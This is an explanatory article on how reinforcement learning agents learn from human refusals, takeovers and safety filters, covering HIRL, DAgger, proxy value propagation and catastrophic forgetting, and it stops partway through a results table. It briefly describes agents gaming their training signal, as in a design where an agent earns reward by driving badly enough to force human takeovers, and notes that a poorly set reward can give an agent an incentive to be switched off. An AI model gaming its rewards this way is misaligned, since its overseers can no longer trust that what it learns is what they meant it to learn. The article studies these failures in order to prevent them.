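# Learning from human interventions and refusals in reinforcement learning

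## What counts as an intervention or a refusal, and what does the agent record?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the result. Much of the theory assumes that nobody intervenes, but in practice a person often watches and can step in. Suppose a car is learning to drive on a real street, with a passenger who has a second brake pedal. As the car approaches a zebra crossing, the software chooses to hold its speed, but the passenger brakes and the car stops safely. The good result came from the passenger's braking, not from the action the software chose. Any method that learns from such moments has to decide what to record about them.

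An intervention is any act by a human overseer that changes or stops what the agent is doing while it runs. A refusal is an intervention in which the overseer prevents a proposed action from reaching the environment. The term never refers here to a chatbot declining a request.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning usually divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in a state s (for the car, its position, speed and camera images), takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A good action may bring a reward only much later, so the agent tries to maximize the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's running estimate of that sum if it takes action a in state s.

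Q-learning is a standard way of correcting the estimate after each step. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the update as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket holds the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent had expected, and the learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. The survey works through a tiny corridor with γ = 0.9, η = 1 and a reward of 1 at the far end. After one pass, only the last cell before the reward has learned anything, a value of 1. A pass later the cell before it stands at 0.9, and after another pass the next one back stands at 0.81. The reward seeps backwards, one cell at a time.

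The formula doesn't depend on who picked the action, so Q-learning can learn from steps taken by an older version of the policy, a very different controller, or a person braking. This is off-policy learning. An on-policy method learns the value of the policy now in use and needs data from that policy. SARSA, an on-policy method, differs from Q-learning only in replacing the maximum value over next actions with the value of the action the agent will take next. Logged human actions therefore suit SARSA badly, though they work well enough for Q-learning. But when a fitted function replaces the table of values, off-policy learning can make the estimates grow without bound.

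### Why trial and error needs the error

Both rules change Q(s, a) only for state-action pairs that the agent has visited. A learner with a table of values has no learned value for driving through an occupied crossing until it has driven through one. A neural network generalises from similar cases, but at least one such case must still have happened.

This hardly matters for many tasks, but it matters a great deal when some actions must never be taken. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call an action catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must not hit pedestrians. They argue that model-free agents, which learn values or policies directly from experience without building a model of how the world works, cannot learn to avoid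 a catastrophic action without prior knowledge until they have tried it, or something like it, and suffered the result. Ordinary trial and error therefore cannot prevent every catastrophe. A bigger penalty doesn't help, because the agent receives it only after the car has hit someone.

Saunders and colleagues consider three ways an agent might avoid making dangerous mistakes in the real world while it learns. It could make them in a simulator, but for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. It could start by copying human demonstrations, but any difference between the human and the copy can be dangerous, and later reinforcement learning can bring catastrophic behaviour back. The most promising option in principle is a model-based agent, which would learn how the world works in safe regions and infer the rest, much as chemists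 avoid some substances that no human has ever been exposed to. This works only if the model is right about places the agent has never been.

An overseer who can refuse actions lets the agent propose a mistake without carrying it out. This works only if the world moves slowly enough for a person to react and the catastrophe is one that somebody can still avert at the last moment ("locally avoidable", in the paper's term). Some driving catastrophes are locally avoidable, but others are not, since an instructor's brake pedal can't help once the car is sliding on ice.

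Software can sometimes refuse actions instead of a human. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that check actions against a model of the system and replace an unsafe action, shift it to the nearest safe one, or exclude it before the agent chooses. These methods require a trustworthy model of the safety-relevant dynamics, and a human is needed when there isn't one. The agent records nearly the same information in both cases, so research on software filters, which includes much of the careful work on what to record, is also useful for human refusals.

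### What the learner gets from each kind of intervention

From a block alone, the agent learns only that it should not take that action in that state. It does not learn what to do instead, yet it may still need to act, since a moving car keeps moving if the agent does nothing. The agent can be made to choose again, or the overseer can send a safe action in place of the refused one. This substitute is also logged, but it is often not a demonstration of good behaviour. In the video game Pong, for example, Saunders and colleagues used "up" as the substitute for every move their automated overseer blocked, which was safe but gave almost no information about how to play well.

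In a takeover, the person takes the controls for a while and then returns them. The learner gets a whole sequence of corrections, starting from a state that the agent reached by its own mistakes, along with the moments when the person took and returned control. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, built a takeover interface for household robots. Touching a grip gives the operator control of both arms, the torso and the wheeled base at once, and letting go returns control to the policy, which plans again from wherever the operator left off. What the correction means depends on why the operator stepped in. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, give the example of a robot washing a cup. The operator may step in to prevent a drop, reposition the cup or finish the washing. If the operator pulls the arm back for protection and the robot copies this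 as a demonstration of how to complete the task, it will learn to retreat.

Disengagement, in which the overseer switches the autonomy off, may be a wise precaution, but it teaches the agent the least of these interventions. It indicates that something recent was unacceptable without identifying which action it was. Unless the person then drives on, the agent also has no example of what would have been better.

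Steps without an intervention also provide weak information. If the overseer didn't refuse an action, they probably didn't consider it catastrophic, but the action may still have been poor, or the overseer may have missed it.

Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, compares interventions with the other ways people teach such agents. Full demonstrations lead quickly to stable behaviour, but they take the most effort, because the person must perform the task repeatedly, and they don't work when the person cannot do it. They also usually come before the agent acts, so they cannot stop anything it does. Ratings require far less of the person. Someone who could never steer a many-jointed arm through a tight space can still judge whether it got there. But it is hard to tell which of many fast actions a late "good" or "bad" refers to, and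 people's standards drift as the agent improves. In a preference comparison, the person sees two stretches of past behaviour and picks the better one. Only an intervention changes a run while it is happening. However, according to Goecks, an agent that learns from interventions must still find good behaviour largely through its own exploration, which is slower and less stable than following examples.

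That last judgement fits a bare refusal better than a takeover. Ai and colleagues trained the same starting policies further on either 100 extra demonstrations or 100 episodes with corrections, gathered over four rounds of retraining. Across eight tasks, average success rose from 25.6% to 58.3% with the demonstrations and to 93.9% with the corrections. On a simulated task of opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%. The real-robot figures come from 25 trials per condition, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance.

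Some cases are borderline. In DAgger, an imitation learning method, an expert reviews the states the agent reached and labels each with the action they would have taken. This is teaching without intervention because the expert doesn't change the run. When a robot asks for help, however, the person who answers does change what happens. A case is harder to classify when a person helps by moving an object, such as a cup, without touching the controls. The robot's proposed and executed actions then match, even though the person contributed to the success.

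### What one logged step must hold

For the zebra crossing, a usable record would contain roughly these fields: the state (40 km/h, twenty metres from an occupied crossing), the proposed action (hold speed), the executed action (brake), the intervention flag (human, refusal) and the outcome (car stationary, no collision, reward 0, run continues). Gao and colleagues ask for about this much, plus what triggered the takeover and where the autonomous, human and resumed segments begin and end. They want separate labels for whether the record is sound, whether the task succeeded, and who was in control. A dropped cup and a frozen camera both give a failed episode, but the robot should learn only from the dropped cup. If an operator rescues a grasp and the robot then finishes the job alone, the episode still counts as assisted.

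The recorded outcome should include why a run ended. Q-learning gives a terminal state a future value of zero. If every step of a task gives a small negative reward, an agent that treats being switched off as an ordinary ending has an incentive to be switched off.

Ai and colleagues record four things at every step: the observation, the executed command, the action the policy proposed, and a label. The label separates original demonstrations, active intervention, autonomous running, and the fifteen frames just before a takeover, which presumably contain whatever prompted the operator to step in. In a simulated task of moving strawberries, a person decided when to step in and when to hand back control, but a script produced the corrective motions. A policy trained to copy everything in the log, including its own errors, fell from 53.2% success to 10.8%, while copying only the demonstrations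 and corrections gave 92.8%. The harm from copying everything varies a good deal with the task, since the two approaches finished almost level on the fridge task, at 88% and 90%.

Confusing the proposed action with the executed one does a subtler kind of harm. Take invented numbers for the crossing. Before the step, holding speed has a Q-value of 8 and braking has 2. The passenger brakes, the reward is 0, and the best action in the new, safe state is worth 10. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, one update gives different results under the four ways of storing a changed action that Krasowski and colleagues distinguish (the penalty here is −20):

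| What goes into the log | Q(hold speed) | Q(brake) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, actual reward | 8.5 | 2 |
| Proposed action, reward plus penalty | −1.5 | 2 |
| Executed action, actual reward | 8 | 5.5 |
| Both entries: proposed with penalty, executed without | −1.5 | 5.5 |

In the top row the rescue has made the dangerous choice look better. Every further rescue will push it up again, towards 9.

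The value of 9 is correct if the passenger counts as part of the environment, because holding speed at a crossing is worth 9 when the passenger always brakes in time. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a software filter this way and deliberately learns the values of proposed actions. If the passenger is removed, the value is wrong at the crossing, where an error is most dangerous. This convention also has a problem while the filter is on. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that different unsafe proposals can lead to the same executed action, in which case the learner sees identical results for all of them. If this happens across much of the action range early in training, the estimated value no longer depends on the action, so the policy has no direction in which to improve and training stalls.

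The agent should also keep the actions it proposed, because on-policy methods raise or lower the probability of actions drawn from the policy, and the passenger's braking was not drawn from it. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect the proposed action to suit on-policy learners and the executed action to suit off-policy ones. *FAITH* (2026) needs both in one system. Its task policy learns on-policy from proposed actions, while the part that evaluates safety learns off-policy from stored experience.

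Storing only the executed action, as in the third row, at least credits the action that ran. The value of braking rises with each stop and passes the value of holding speed on the third. But the value of holding speed doesn't change, because the update leaves out the refused proposal. If it had started at 10, no number of stops would have lowered it, and the car would keep proposing to hold speed for as long as someone kept refusing. The rows with a penalty fix this by giving the refused proposal its own negative reward, and a penalty like this improved training in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments with a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, because the environment returns no reward for an action that did not run.

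## Can an agent learn that an action is bad without completing it?

An agent can learn that an action is bad without completing it if a human overseer blocks the action and the agent receives a penalty as if it had gone ahead. Saunders and colleagues call this scheme "human intervention reinforcement learning" (HIRL) in *Trial without Error*. In two Atari games, the agent learned this way without a single catastrophe. But it did not reliably retain what it had learned, so the blocking had to continue.

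### How HIRL turns a refusal into a penalty

A person sits between the agent and the environment and watches every step:

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a.
2. The person judges whether taking a in s would be catastrophic.
3. If it would not, the action goes through and the agent receives the ordinary reward.
4. If it would, the person sends a safe action a* to the environment instead, and the environment moves to whatever state a* leads to.
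5. The agent receives a penalty r*, a large negative number, in place of the reward that a* earned. It learns from the step as if its own action had run.

Nothing in the agent's experience marks the step as a refusal. A Pong agent that presses "down" near the bottom of the screen sees its paddle go up and its reward drop sharply, just as it would if this were a rule of the game. A Q-learning agent then lowers the Q-value of "down" in that state. A policy-gradient agent, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, makes "down" less likely. HIRL changes only what passes between the agent and the environment, so it works with both kinds of agent and with model-based agents.

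The person's decisions are also logged and later used to train a classifier called the Blocker, which then takes over the blocking. In the design of Saunders and colleagues, the Blocker stays active permanently.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which shares two authors with HIRL, had already proposed a more general arrangement called "protocol programs". These are wrappers that control the states an agent sees, the rewards it gets and the actions it sends out. Changing rewards, training in a simulator and refusing actions can all be written as short programs of this form, and none of them depends on how the agent learns. The drawback is that the agent cannot ask the person a useful question, and the person does not know what the agent has already learned.

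One example is a small grid with lava pits, where reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, entering lava gives −200 and entering any other square gives 0. When the agent tries to step into lava, the wrapper doesn't send the action to the environment. Instead, it returns the agent's current square as the next state, with a reward of −200 or lower. This works in a grid, where nothing changes until the agent's next action, but not for a moving car, which keeps moving when an action is blocked.

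Abel and colleagues also worked out how an overseer with imperfect Q-value estimates can avoid refusing the best action. If every estimate is within β of the true value, the best action can look up to β worse than it is while another looks up to β better, so the best action never appears more than 2β behind. An overseer who refuses only actions that appear more than 2β behind will therefore never refuse the best one, and any action the overseer allows is at most 4β worse than the best. The proof covers the loss from a single action, so a policy that lost that much at every step could lose more in total.

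### A worked example

In the zebra crossing example, suppose the car has just two actions, go and stop, which both start with a Q-value of 0. The learning rate is 0.5, the penalty is −10, and we ignore future rewards. The car proposes to go and the passenger brakes. The update moves the value of go halfway from 0 to −10, which gives −5. A second refusal moves it halfway from −5 to −10, which gives −7.5, and a third moves it to −8.75. Go now has a much lower value than stop, even though the car has never driven through the crossing.

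After the first refusal, the refused action already had the lower estimated value, so a car that always took the action with the higher value would have stopped by itself from then on. The later refusals happen because learning agents sometimes try actions at random.

Suppose the log contains only the executed action, stop, with an ordinary reward of −1 for the lost time. The value of stop falls to −0.5, then −0.75, then −0.875. As in the earlier example, the value of the refused action doesn't change, so go stays at 0.

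| Refusals so far | Go, with the penalty logged | Go, with only "stop" logged | Stop, with only "stop" logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −7.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −8.75 | 0 | −0.875 |

Because stopping now costs something, every refusal makes the refused action look better by comparison.

Quadrotor simulations by Krasowski and colleagues support the same conclusion. On average across five learning algorithms with ten runs each, penalising the proposed action gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Logging only the safe action lowered performance when the filter replaced unsafe actions outright, but helped when the filter moved them to the nearest safe action. They suggest the drop occurs because a replacement is often unlike anything the current policy would have chosen. The drop was most visible with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm.

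If the agent could have chosen the substitute action itself, any penalty below the ordinary reward for that action will eventually make the agent value the refused action less. Adding future rewards back into the example doesn't change this. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a next state worth 10, a refused go and a voluntary stop each gain 9, because both leave the car standing at the crossing. Go settles at −1 and stop at 8. The gap is still 9, the difference between the penalty and the ordinary reward for stopping. Small penalties can also work in practice. Abel and colleagues had a simulated taxi learn to deliver a passenger and refused any attempt to drop the passenger at the wrong place. The refusals sped up learning even though the penalty was only 0.01.

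Without the block, a car could drive through the crossing, and the penalty would have to outweigh anything the car might gain on the other side.

To learn this way, the agent must also propose the unsafe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a filter that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the agent never proposes one and is never penalized for it. The agent is just as safe while the filter is on, but it learns nothing about the actions the filter removes.

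### What the penalty does not teach

The penalty doesn't measure how bad the outcome would have been. The value of "go" approaches −10 because someone set the penalty to −10. If the penalty is fixed and the overseer refuses both actions, the agent learns the same value for hitting a pedestrian as for clipping a traffic cone.

A software filter can sometimes do better by grading how dangerous a command was. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained simulated drones under a filter that changes an unsafe command as little as possible. They made the penalty grow with the square of the change, reasoning that a command needing a large correction was more dangerous. In their trials, this penalty worked better than the others they tested. The method needs commands that vary by amount, such as rotor thrust, because there is no obvious way to measure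 how far "up" is from "down" on a joystick. Even a large correction to the thrust doesn't show whether the drone would have hit a wall or a person.

The agent also can't learn from the penalty alone why the action was bad. A single refusal is consistent with the car having to stop because of the pedestrian, the stripes on the road or the rain. More refusals in varied conditions would narrow down the reason, but slowly. Saunders and colleagues suggest adding explanations of exactly why an action was catastrophic. Each label would take more work, but the Blocker might need fewer of them.

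The agent also does not learn what to do elsewhere. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at aliens from behind protective barriers, the overseer refused to let the agent shoot the left barrier. The agent then stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went near the other two barriers, so the overseer had no chance to refuse shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for it to move would have taken about 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

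*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives a more general account of this problem. In its example, an overseer stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid every intervention by landing gently or by never going near the ground. In the paper's terms, interventions are informative to the extent that avoiding them forces the agent to do the task well. The number of policies that avoid intervention ranges from one, when the overseer steps in at every departure from the best action, to a great many, when the overseer objects only to one bad action in one state.

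Their lander has no other reward, which makes the problem worse. A HIRL agent still receives the game's score, so it is rewarded for more than avoiding bad actions. Even so, the Space Invaders agent stayed in its corner for a long time.

### The Atari experiments

An Atari agent's deaths do no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues chose certain events to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The agent can avoid each of these by changing its action just beforehand, so the overseer doesn't have to play well. In Space Invaders, the replacement for a blocked action was the same move without the shot.

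Saunders and Sastry, two of the paper's authors, oversaw a new agent for about 4.5 hours as it played a slowed-down game, and they blocked every catastrophe. The Blocker then replaced them, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Pong and Road Runner agents used A3C, a policy-gradient method. The Space Invaders agent used Double DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

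For comparison, the authors trained other agents whose catastrophic actions a person blocked only at first. After that, the actions went ahead and the agents received the penalty. In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best score the agents achieved, so no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. The rate of catastrophes should therefore fall quickly towards zero.

The HIRL agents learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well and caused no catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, where the agent can die in more varied ways, HIRL made catastrophes about fifty times rarer but did not eliminate them. The agents without the block kept causing catastrophes in every game. In Pong they caused only tens over roughly 16 million frames, far fewer than the agents without oversight, but the total kept rising.

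Refusing actions changes how the game responds to the agent, but this does not seem to have made the game harder to learn, because the HIRL agents improved faster than the penalised agents and scored higher. Part of the difference in scores probably comes from the penalties themselves, since the penalised agent's average reward in Space Invaders was far below zero.

The perfect records need some qualification, because Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders that a classifier could learn easily. The Space Invaders comparison also has a weakness, which they mention only briefly. Double DQN clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for hitting a barrier could not be larger than the reward for hitting an alien. Judging by the chart in the 2018 version of the paper, the penalised agent hit its barriers more than 100,000 times in about seven million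 frames. It may have done so because shooting through a barrier was worth the penalty, rather than because it had forgotten the penalty. Pong is the better test of whether an agent remembers a penalty, because the penalty there was large enough to make avoiding the catastrophe worthwhile.

### Why the Pong agent forgot

A table of Q-values doesn't forget. Once go stands at −8.75, it stays there until the car proposes it again. A neural network keeps everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, so an update for one state also shifts its output for others. Researchers call the loss of earlier learning through later training catastrophic forgetting. ("Catastrophic" refers here to the size of the loss, and has nothing to do with catastrophic actions.)

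This problem gets worse when the agent succeeds, because an agent that has learned to avoid an action stops producing examples of it, and its new experience contains nothing to correct a drift in the wrong direction. Eventually the action looks acceptable again, and the agent tries it, is penalised and relearns to avoid it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, named this cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to roll a boulder uphill for ever, and observed it even on toy problems. A memory of past steps helps only while it contains the relevant steps. A3C has no such memory, and the Double DQN agent in Space Invaders kept its latest million steps.

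Random action selection is another possible explanation for the Pong results. A3C samples actions according to their probabilities, so it will occasionally take even a very unlikely one. Saunders and colleagues tested this by counting how often the HIRL agent attempted a catastrophe, which was safe because the Blocker was still there. They removed the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and they prevented any forgetting by setting the learning rate to zero. The table gives the attempts per episode.

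| How the agent picks its action | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued raised the rate of attempts from about one episode in 83 to one in 13, so chance was not the main cause. Switching off learning but keeping the randomness reduced the rate to about one in 333, and switching off both left no attempts. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

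The paper doesn't explain why the agent without randomness did worse. One possibility is that an agent with some randomness occasionally tries the catastrophic action while that action's probability is still low, and each penalty lowers the probability again. An agent that always takes its most probable action isn't penalized for the catastrophic action until that action has become the most probable one. It may then need several penalties before it chooses something else.

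Abel and colleagues saw no such relapse in an earlier test with Catcher, a simplified form of Pong, in which the catastrophe was moving the paddle too fast. They compared an agent that a program blocked from speeding with one that was free to speed but received a large penalty for it. After 400,000 actions, the penalized agent had almost caught up with the blocked one, though its total return over the whole run was about five times worse. But Catcher gave the agent a few numbers instead of a screen image, and the run was much shorter than the millions of frames in Pong. The published curve also shows an average score, which would make rare relapses hard to see.

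The Pong result means that the block must stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning. The Blocker can keep blocking reliably because its own training has ended. It is also a neural network, so it would presumably forget too if it kept training only on the agent's increasingly safe play.

An agent that has finished learning is in a better position. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says the process is meant to end with a policy that no longer proposes the blocked actions and "should then be safe for deployment". The zero in the table supports this for a frozen agent in the game it trained on. But freezing keeps whatever the agent has learned at that moment, and the probability swings as high as 0.3, so somebody would have to check that it was low when the agent was frozen.

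Lipton and colleagues tried to keep the agent from forgetting catastrophes. They trained a second model to predict whether a catastrophe was close, and subtracted its estimate from the agent's learning target. The agent therefore received a penalty for approaching danger even when its recent experience contained no catastrophes. This helped on several Atari games and solved some environments that the ordinary agent could not. However, the penalty only discourages a dangerous action and does not block the agent from taking it.

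### Does learned avoidance last in newer agents?

These agents were small and date from 2017. The Pong agent processed the screen as a 42-by-42-pixel grey image, using four convolutional layers and one memory layer. Later research gives little reason to think the problem has gone away, although none of the experiments below repeats the Pong test with human refusals.

Some of that research concerns how unstable these networks are even within a single task. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that an agent's preferred action changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. They found this in a typical setup, DQN on Atari games, and it was not specific to one algorithm or game. They think the changes may be useful as a form of exploration, but this is a problem for a refused action, because the agent may try it again. *Improving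 Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes such churn as arguably an innate property of neural networks and links it closely to catastrophic forgetting.

Other experiments change the task but keep the safety rule. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a series of household tasks with a coffee mug nearby. Tipping the mug was a violation in every task. With CPO, an established algorithm for learning under safety constraints, violations jumped when the task switched from turning a tap to pressing a button. They jumped again when the button task returned, although the agent had already trained on it under the same rule.

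Another method from the same team retains more of what it learned by protecting the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward for every violation. It avoided the jumps, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, against 85% for CPO. Its avoidance of violations may be partly due to inactivity, since an arm that seldom completes a task has fewer chances to knock over a mug. The results were better on a simulated running robot that had a speed limit and lost and regained its legs during training. Compared with an ordinary agent, the method cut total violations from about 7,400 to about 390 but earned about a fifth less reward.

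Those agents could break the rule while they learned, and no overseer stopped them. The experiments are therefore better evidence about penalties than about refusals. Even so, HIRL relies on a penalty for whatever the agent itself learns, and the penalties in these experiments faded or took substantial resources to preserve. A thesis from August 2026, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, still describes learning tasks in sequence as a major unresolved problem. Large language models can similarly lose safety training during later fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes a new training method to address this and reports that it preserves more of the safety training.

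Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used drones to test what happens when the filter that blocks actions is removed after training. The drones had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so following the path exactly meant breaking the rule. The researchers varied how heavily they penalized a drone for needing a correction, then tested each trained policy with and without the filter. The return measures only how well the drone followed the path, with a maximum of 250.

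| Weight of the penalty | Return with the filter | Return with the filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a light penalty, the policy depended on the filter and could hardly fly without it. With a heavier penalty, it flew about equally well with or without the filter, although results at a penalty weight of 10 varied considerably between runs. Every policy broke the limits once the filter was removed, though the heavily penalised ones did so less often. The policies had never fully learned the limits, and they could not have forgotten them because they were no longer learning.

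This also limits where the earlier arithmetic about small penalties applies. At the crossing, the agent had two separate actions, so a small difference in value was enough to decide between them. A drone can command slightly too much thrust, and a penalty on the square of a small correction is close to zero. The penalty weight that gave the best flying under the filter was therefore a poor choice for a drone that would later fly without the filter.

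Several research groups now plan to keep the filter permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained under a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, and keeps the same filter running in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies a similar design to robots and says that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical. Its policies learn to choose actions that the filter rarely needs to override, and the filter stays in place for when it does.

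## What does a human's correction teach beyond the refusal?

A car that has learned from refusals not to hold its speed at the zebra crossing might swerve instead, or stop thirty metres early and stay there. If the passenger takes over, brakes smoothly, waits for the pedestrian and drives on, the log also contains an example of what to do. Learning methods differ in which parts of this log they use and in how much they rely on the human's actions being right.

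### Compounding error and DAgger

The simplest way to learn from human actions is to copy them. In behavioural cloning, a person performs the task and a network learns to predict the person's action from the sensor readings at each moment. Its training examples all come from situations the person encountered. If the network is driving a car, a small steering error takes the car somewhere the person never drove. The network's predictions are worse there, so it makes another error and the car drifts further away.

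*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much a copy's errors can compound. Suppose the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step on the expert's own path, and the task lasts T steps. If errors had no after-effects, the copy would make about Tε of them. In the worst case, it gets every step wrong after its first error, which can come at any step, so the expected total is roughly T²ε/2. The general bound is T²ε. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and T at 100, the copy would average 0.1 errors per run without after-effects and about 5 in the worst case. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the worst case.

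Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels every state it visits with the action they would have taken there.
3. The learner trains again on all the labels collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. More laps of ordinary demonstration did not help, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, using one lap (about 1,000 labelled images) per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program served as the expert, a policy trained only on the expert's recordings kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from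 further back, so its recordings had no examples of standing right next to an obstacle. DAgger collected labels for those positions.

DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T, the length of the run. If the expert cannot recover, as when the car is sliding on ice, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

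### What HG-DAgger changes, and what both methods discard

DAgger works better with a planning program as the labeller than with a person. A human labeller cannot prevent a crash and has to choose a steering angle without feeling the car respond. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) describe an earlier drone project in which people labelled each flight afterwards from slowed-down video. They warn that such labels can fail to distinguish a minor course correction from a sharp turn.

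HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger that Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues published in 2019, lets the person decide when to take over. The learner imitates only what the person does while in control. Goecks and colleagues used a similar scheme to teach a simulated drone to land on a small platform, starting with demonstrations and then adding takeovers. For the same amount of human interaction, the resulting policies completed the task more often than policies trained on demonstrations alone, and they needed 32% less data on average.

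A DAgger dataset contains the expert's preferred action in each state. Because nobody intervenes during the learner's attempt, the dataset does not show whether the learner's own action was unacceptable or only slightly different from the expert's. HG-DAgger could learn this from the timing of the takeovers, but it leaves the overridden actions out of training, along with the stretches in which the car drove well enough that the person did not take over. Neither method uses the outcome of the attempt, so neither can find out that a different action would have worked better than the expert's.

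### Proxy value propagation

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use the overridden actions and the uneventful stretches as well. Their method, PVP, logs two actions at every step of a takeover: h, which the human executed, and n, which the agent proposed. It trains a network of Q-values without any task reward, by minimizing the sum of two averages:

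- over takeover steps: [Q(s, h) − 1]² + [Q(s, n) + 1]²
- over all steps: [Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]²

Here a is whichever action reached the environment. The takeover term pulls the value of the human's action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1. The other term is the ordinary Q-learning error without the reward, and it spreads these labels to steps that have none. The policy then favours the actions with the highest values.

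When the passenger takes the controls twenty metres before the crossing, the value of braking in that state moves towards +1 and the value of holding speed moves towards −1. One step earlier, the car was cruising without intervention, so that step has no label. But it led to a state whose best action is now worth about 1, so with γ at 0.99, as in the paper, its own value moves towards 0.99. The value of the step before that moves towards 0.98. At ten steps a second, the value is still about 0.5 seven seconds before the takeover. Driving up to the crossing therefore gains a positive value without anyone writing a reward for it.

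The −1 does not spread back to earlier states in the same way, because the update uses only the highest value among the next state's actions. It applies to "hold speed" in that state and in others that the network represents similarly. For continuous controls such as steering, the method uses the value of the policy's own choice instead of the maximum, so a −1 can spread back for as long as the policy still makes that choice. If the car had approached the crossing too fast, the acceleration that made the takeover necessary would also move towards a high value, because the loss penalizes only what the agent proposes during the takeover.

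The agent keeps proposing actions throughout the takeover, and each one gets a target value of −1, even if it matches the passenger's braking. In that case, the two targets cancel and pull the value towards 0.

A simpler design would give a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each overridden one. Peng, Mo and colleagues explain why this fails. Q-learning needs the state that followed each action, and nobody knows what would have followed an overridden one, so the −1 can't be used. That leaves only the +1, which the agent can collect by driving so badly that the human always takes over. In their preliminary test, an agent trained this way learned nothing, however much the human intervened. HIRL fills in the missing state with the one that followed the substitute action. PVP sets the overridden action's value directly, so it doesn't need a next state.

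### Human data and crashes in driving simulators

Several groups have tested methods of this kind in driving simulators, where crashes are harmless. In human-AI copilot optimization (HACO; Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), the agent also learns from takeovers without a task reward. HACO raises the value of the human's action above that of the overridden action, but sets no fixed limit on either value. HAIM-DRL (2024) adds the goal of minimizing disruption to surrounding traffic.

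Peng, Mo and colleagues compared PVP with HACO and other methods in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new roads with traffic and obstacles. Real people supervised the agents from a keyboard. The table includes intervention weighted regression (IWR), an imitation method that also keeps the agent's own steps. It also includes SAC, the most successful of the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, which learned from a hand-written reward with no human supervisor.

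| Method | Steps driven by the human | Total steps | Crashes during training | Success on unseen roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |
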